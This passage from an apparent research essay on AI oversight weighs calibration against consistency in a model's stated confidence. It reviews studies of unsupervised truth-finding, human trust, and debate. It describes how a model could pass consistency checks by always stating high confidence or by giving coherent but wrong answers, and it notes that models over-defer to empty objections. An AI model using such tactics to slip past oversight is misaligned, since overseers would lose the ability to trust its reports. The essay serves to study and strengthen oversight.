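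Other studies found partial transfer. In *CALIBER* (2026), training models with 7 and 30 billion parameters on mathematics also improved their calibration on science and trivia questions, but the paper concludes that calibration on unfamiliar material "remains challenging". *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) tested corrections to token probabilities. A correction fitted on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, consistently improved calibration on a harder version, but corrections fitted on the harder version generally worsened calibration on GSM8K.

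Overseers need transfer from easy to hard questions, so that result is encouraging. But the study recommends fitting corrections on questions about as hard as the target, and an overseer can't do that without answers to such questions.

All these questions have answers. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to uncheckable questions by mixing solutions to mathematics problems with political value judgements. A good method would give high truth scores to correct solutions, low scores to wrong ones and intermediate scores to the political statements. The methods tested on Llama 3.1 70B did significantly worse on this mixture than on ordinary data. Their scores came from token probabilities and probes, so stated confidence might behave differently.

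The premise that transfer is uncertain therefore holds. Still, overconfidence usually grows with difficulty, so overseers should expect a model to be more overconfident on very hard questions than on the ones they can check.

### Whether coherent answers are true

The four premises show that overseers can measure consistency where they can't measure calibration. But relying on consistency is justified only if consistent answers are also more likely to be right, and Christiano and the commenter disagreed about a very similar claim.

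Christiano's example is a model that has learned English and French from ordinary text. People who don't know French can use reference books to check its explanations of grammar and vocabulary, but they can't check what it says about the tone of a sentence. Christiano suggested training the model to answer correctly about grammar and vocabulary, and to give answers about tone that are at least plausible and consistent with its other answers.

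The commenter expected this to make the answers much more plausible but only somewhat more correct, which might hide the problem. Christiano replied that each added check rules out some bad ways of answering, until the question is whether telling the truth is the easiest remaining way to pass. The commenter thought too many other ways would remain, because a model could pass with "coherent-but-often-inaccurate" answers. Christiano doubted such answers would be easy to produce, since a model has to understand what people mean by the words to answer coherently. He thought honesty would become much more plausible if the answers stayed coherent however people investigated them, including with checks not used in training. The commenter remained pessimistic but agreed that nobody had really tried.

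Christiano's reply seems weaker when applied to stated confidence, because a model can pass any test of rewording or repetition without any understanding, by always stating 95%. Checks that connect different answers would be harder to pass, since a model can't coherently give 95% to both London and Cambridge as Babbage's birthplace.

Later experiments give each of them some support. Wen and colleagues had a pretrained model label claims as true or false without showing it any correct labels. A search algorithm looked for the set of labels with the highest score,

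$$U = \alpha P - I,$$

where $P$ measures how well the model can predict each label from all the others, $I$ counts contradictions, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. Marking two different answers to the same problem as true would be a contradiction. Without $P$, any set of labels free of contradictions would do. Without $I$, the algorithm could get a high score by giving every claim the same label.

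Models trained on the resulting labels were about as accurate as models trained on correct labels, on both mathematics solutions and questions about common misconceptions. In the blog task, the method was right about 80% of the time, while the human labels were perfectly consistent but only 60% accurate.

The method did no better than chance when Wen and colleagues defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun. The model had no information about this preference, so there was no reason for a coherent set of labels to match it. Truth is probably easier to find because pretrained models already have a concept of it, but the method could find another concept instead.

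Canavan and colleagues set up such a competition by giving Llama 3.1 8B pairs of solutions to mathematics problems, one right and one wrong, and adding to the prompt that a character agreed with one of the two, chosen at random. A model that always picks the solution the character agreed with is as free of contradictions as one that always picks the right solution. Performance dropped most when the added feature was most salient to the model, and no method was reliable across the tests. Combining unlabelled hard questions with labelled easy ones, as in Christiano's proposal, only sometimes helped.

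### The argument for calibration

An overseer who weighs the effort of a review against the harm of an error needs to know the actual chance of an error. ffrench-Constant and colleagues recommend testing calibration directly when people use a model's confidence to decide which answers to route elsewhere, withhold or review. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) adds that calibrated token probabilities aren't enough for users, who rely on what a model states and how it hedges. Both papers compare calibration with accuracy rather than with consistency. Recchia and colleagues come closer to this section's question, warning that searching for contradictions would probably fail against a model with "internally consistent yet incorrect" beliefs.

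Consistency tests measure only one part of the Brier score, the variance across prompts, and miss the error that all the prompts share. Xia and colleagues' results suggest how large that shared error can be. On PopQA, the variance of stated confidence was at most 0.01, while the average calibration error of 61 points implies a shared error of roughly 0.37 or more. Making those models perfectly consistent would therefore have made them only slightly less misleading.

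### Calibration in every context

A third position is that confidence should be calibrated in every context the overseer will meet, including different wordings and sessions, hard and easy questions, and conversations before and after pushback. Overseers would use consistency checks to find calibration failures. This position is an inference from the results on multicalibration, not a view stated in that research.

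Consistency tests can put a lower limit on the error in a model's stated confidence without known answers. If a model states 60% and 80% confidence in the same answer, the average squared distance of the two figures from the answer's chance of being right is at least 0.01, the square of half the gap. If both figures are 95%, the lower limit is zero, but the error can still be large.

Consistency can also extend a calibration result to a new context. If a model is calibrated on a set of questions under one wording, and gives the same answers with the same confidence under another, it must be calibrated under the second wording too, and nobody has to grade the answers again. This doesn't work for a new set of questions, so consistency can't show that a model calibrated on checkable questions is also calibrated on uncheckable ones.

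Christiano described how a consistency requirement can make an uncheckable answer right when checkable answers completely determine it and are themselves right. For example, if an overseer has good reason to trust a model's estimates of 90% for event A and 50% for event B if A happens, the model's probability that both happen has to be 45%.

The commenter objected that most consistency checks can show that an answer is bad but not that it is good. Few important questions have answers that follow completely from answers people can check. For instance, someone who knows only that Argentina survived the group stage of the World Cup can't tell whether it won the tournament.

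On this third position, calibration matters more because the overseer's decisions depend on it. Consistency is most useful where calibration can't be measured, but even there it can only expose errors. An overseer should therefore distrust a confidence that changes for no reason, but shouldn't trust one merely because it stays the same.

### Choosing what to check

When an overseer can review only a fixed number of answers, the ranking of the answers by confidence matters more than either property. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) deals with limited review budgets and cites earlier work in which people check the least confident outputs first. Raising or lowering every confidence by 10 points wouldn't change that order.

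Suppose an overseer can review 200 of 1,000 answers from the invented calibrated model, which has a 90% chance of being right on half the questions and a 50% chance on the rest. With the sharp wording, the model gives those figures, so the overseer can choose all 200 from the harder half and find about 100 of the 300 errors. With the flat wording, it gives 70% for everything, so the overseer has to choose at random and finds about 60. The model is calibrated under both wordings. With the overconfident model, the overseer also has to choose at random and finds about 80 of its 400 errors.

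Calibration matters again when the overseer decides how many answers to send for review, because that depends on how many errors there are to find. A review is also worth doing only if it can improve the answer. *Risk Is Not Review Value* gives a review policy credit for repairs only under rules set in advance. If no reviewer can tell whether an answer is right, reviewing it achieves little, and low confidence is mainly a reason not to act on it.

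### Testimony and confirmation bias

Overseers who can't have an answer reviewed must decide how much to trust the model. Recchia and colleagues ran two studies of such overseers, using models whose answers were right 75% of the time. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, medicine and the artificial language Lojban, and few participants could be expected to know the answers.

In the first study, 192 people each answered four two-option questions, then discussed them with GPT-3.5 and answered again. The average probability they gave to the model's answer rose from 53% to 81%. Their final accuracy was 71%, slightly but significantly below the model's 75%.

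The model's initial answer was wrong in 192 cases, and participants still gave the right answer in 72 of them. In 20 of the 72, the model supported the right answer during the conversation. In another 40, participants found contradictions in what the model said, worked out the answer by combining its replies to different questions, or did both. Inconsistency therefore helped some overseers catch errors. This strategy depends on the model contradicting itself, which is why the researchers' warning about internally consistent mistakes matters.

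People had more time and could use outside sources in the second study, in which 106 freelancers each read GPT-4's answers to 48 questions and spent about 20 minutes per question researching online. After this research, they were more confident in the model's answers, even when those answers were wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports existing beliefs. Participants may have become more confident in the final answer whenever they found support for any of the model's claims. Half of them also received research questions written by the model, but this didn't improve their accuracy, which was 73% with the questions and 74% without. Ten other people who did the research without seeing the model's answers were also right 73% of the time.

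A longer cross-examination may not help either. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed data from Bowman and colleagues' experiment and found that participants were less likely to answer general knowledge questions correctly if they had exchanged more than one message with the assistant. But people may talk longer about questions they find hard, so the extra messages may not have caused the errors.

These studies didn't give participants a confidence figure for each answer. If they had, seeing the same 95% each time might have made people surer of wrong answers as well as right ones, as the supporting evidence they found online did. This is speculation, but the value of such repetition can be calculated. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* treats the overseer as fallible and bases its guarantees on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person makes a mistake in carrying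 it out.

Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right, the overseer makes no mistakes, and right answers always pass a consistency test. If a wrong answer has a 50% chance of passing each test, passing once raises the chance that the answer is right to 75%, and passing five independent tests raises it to 98%. Five rewordings of one question are unlikely to be independent tests, though. And if the model's mistakes are as stable as its right answers, every wrong answer passes and the chance stays at 60% however often the overseer asks.

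Making an unsure model sound unsure may not help people much in spotting its errors. In *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026), researchers ranked responses by confidence and rewrote the least confident ones to express uncertainty, without changing their conclusions. They measured confidence using stated confidence, P(True) and average token probability. The rewriting didn't usefully help raters spot errors with any of these measures, because wrong answers often didn't get low confidence. An overseer needs confidence to be lower for wrong answers than for right ones, and neither consistency nor overall calibration guarantees that.

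### Debate

Pushback is part of every debate, so a debater's confidence should fall when the opponent makes a good argument and stay the same when the argument is empty. Current models may not do this. Kumaran and colleagues found that models often give too much weight to opposing advice, and Zhang and colleagues found that calibration usually worsens after objections that contain no evidence.

A calibration test over all debates could miss this failure. Suppose half of an opponent's arguments are good and half are empty, and the debater's position is right in 50% of debates with a good argument and 80% of those with an empty one. A debater that states 65% after every argument is calibrated overall and consistent, but its confidence doesn't help the judge tell which arguments were good. Researchers would have to measure calibration separately for good and empty arguments to detect the problem.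 They could also reword an argument to see whether confidence stays the same, then replace it with an empty one to see whether confidence changes.

The judge's confidence also matters. In their first study, Recchia and colleagues showed half the participants an argument for each of the two options before the conversation, much like a one-round debate. These participants moved less towards the model's answer, multiplying its odds by about 3 on average, compared with about 5 for the others. They were not significantly more accurate overall, although an exploratory analysis showed higher accuracy when the model was wrong.

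Their Brier score was worse, 0.376 compared with 0.329. The model was right three times out of four, so participants who deferred to it were usually confident in a right answer. Arguments for both sides made people less confident in the right answers as well as the wrong ones. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how often the model is wrong and how serious its errors are. If an oversight method is meant to catch rare but serious errors, an average score over mostly right answers could make it look worse than it is.

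*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* points out that formal analyses of debate define the correct answer by human judgement, so their guarantees don't account for a biased judge. A judge who knows or can guess which answer the model prefers may favour that side before the debate begins. Telling the judge the model's confidence in advance could strengthen this bias, even if the confidence is calibrated. As a precaution, the judge could record a verdict before seeing the model's confidence, but Recchia and colleagues did not test this.
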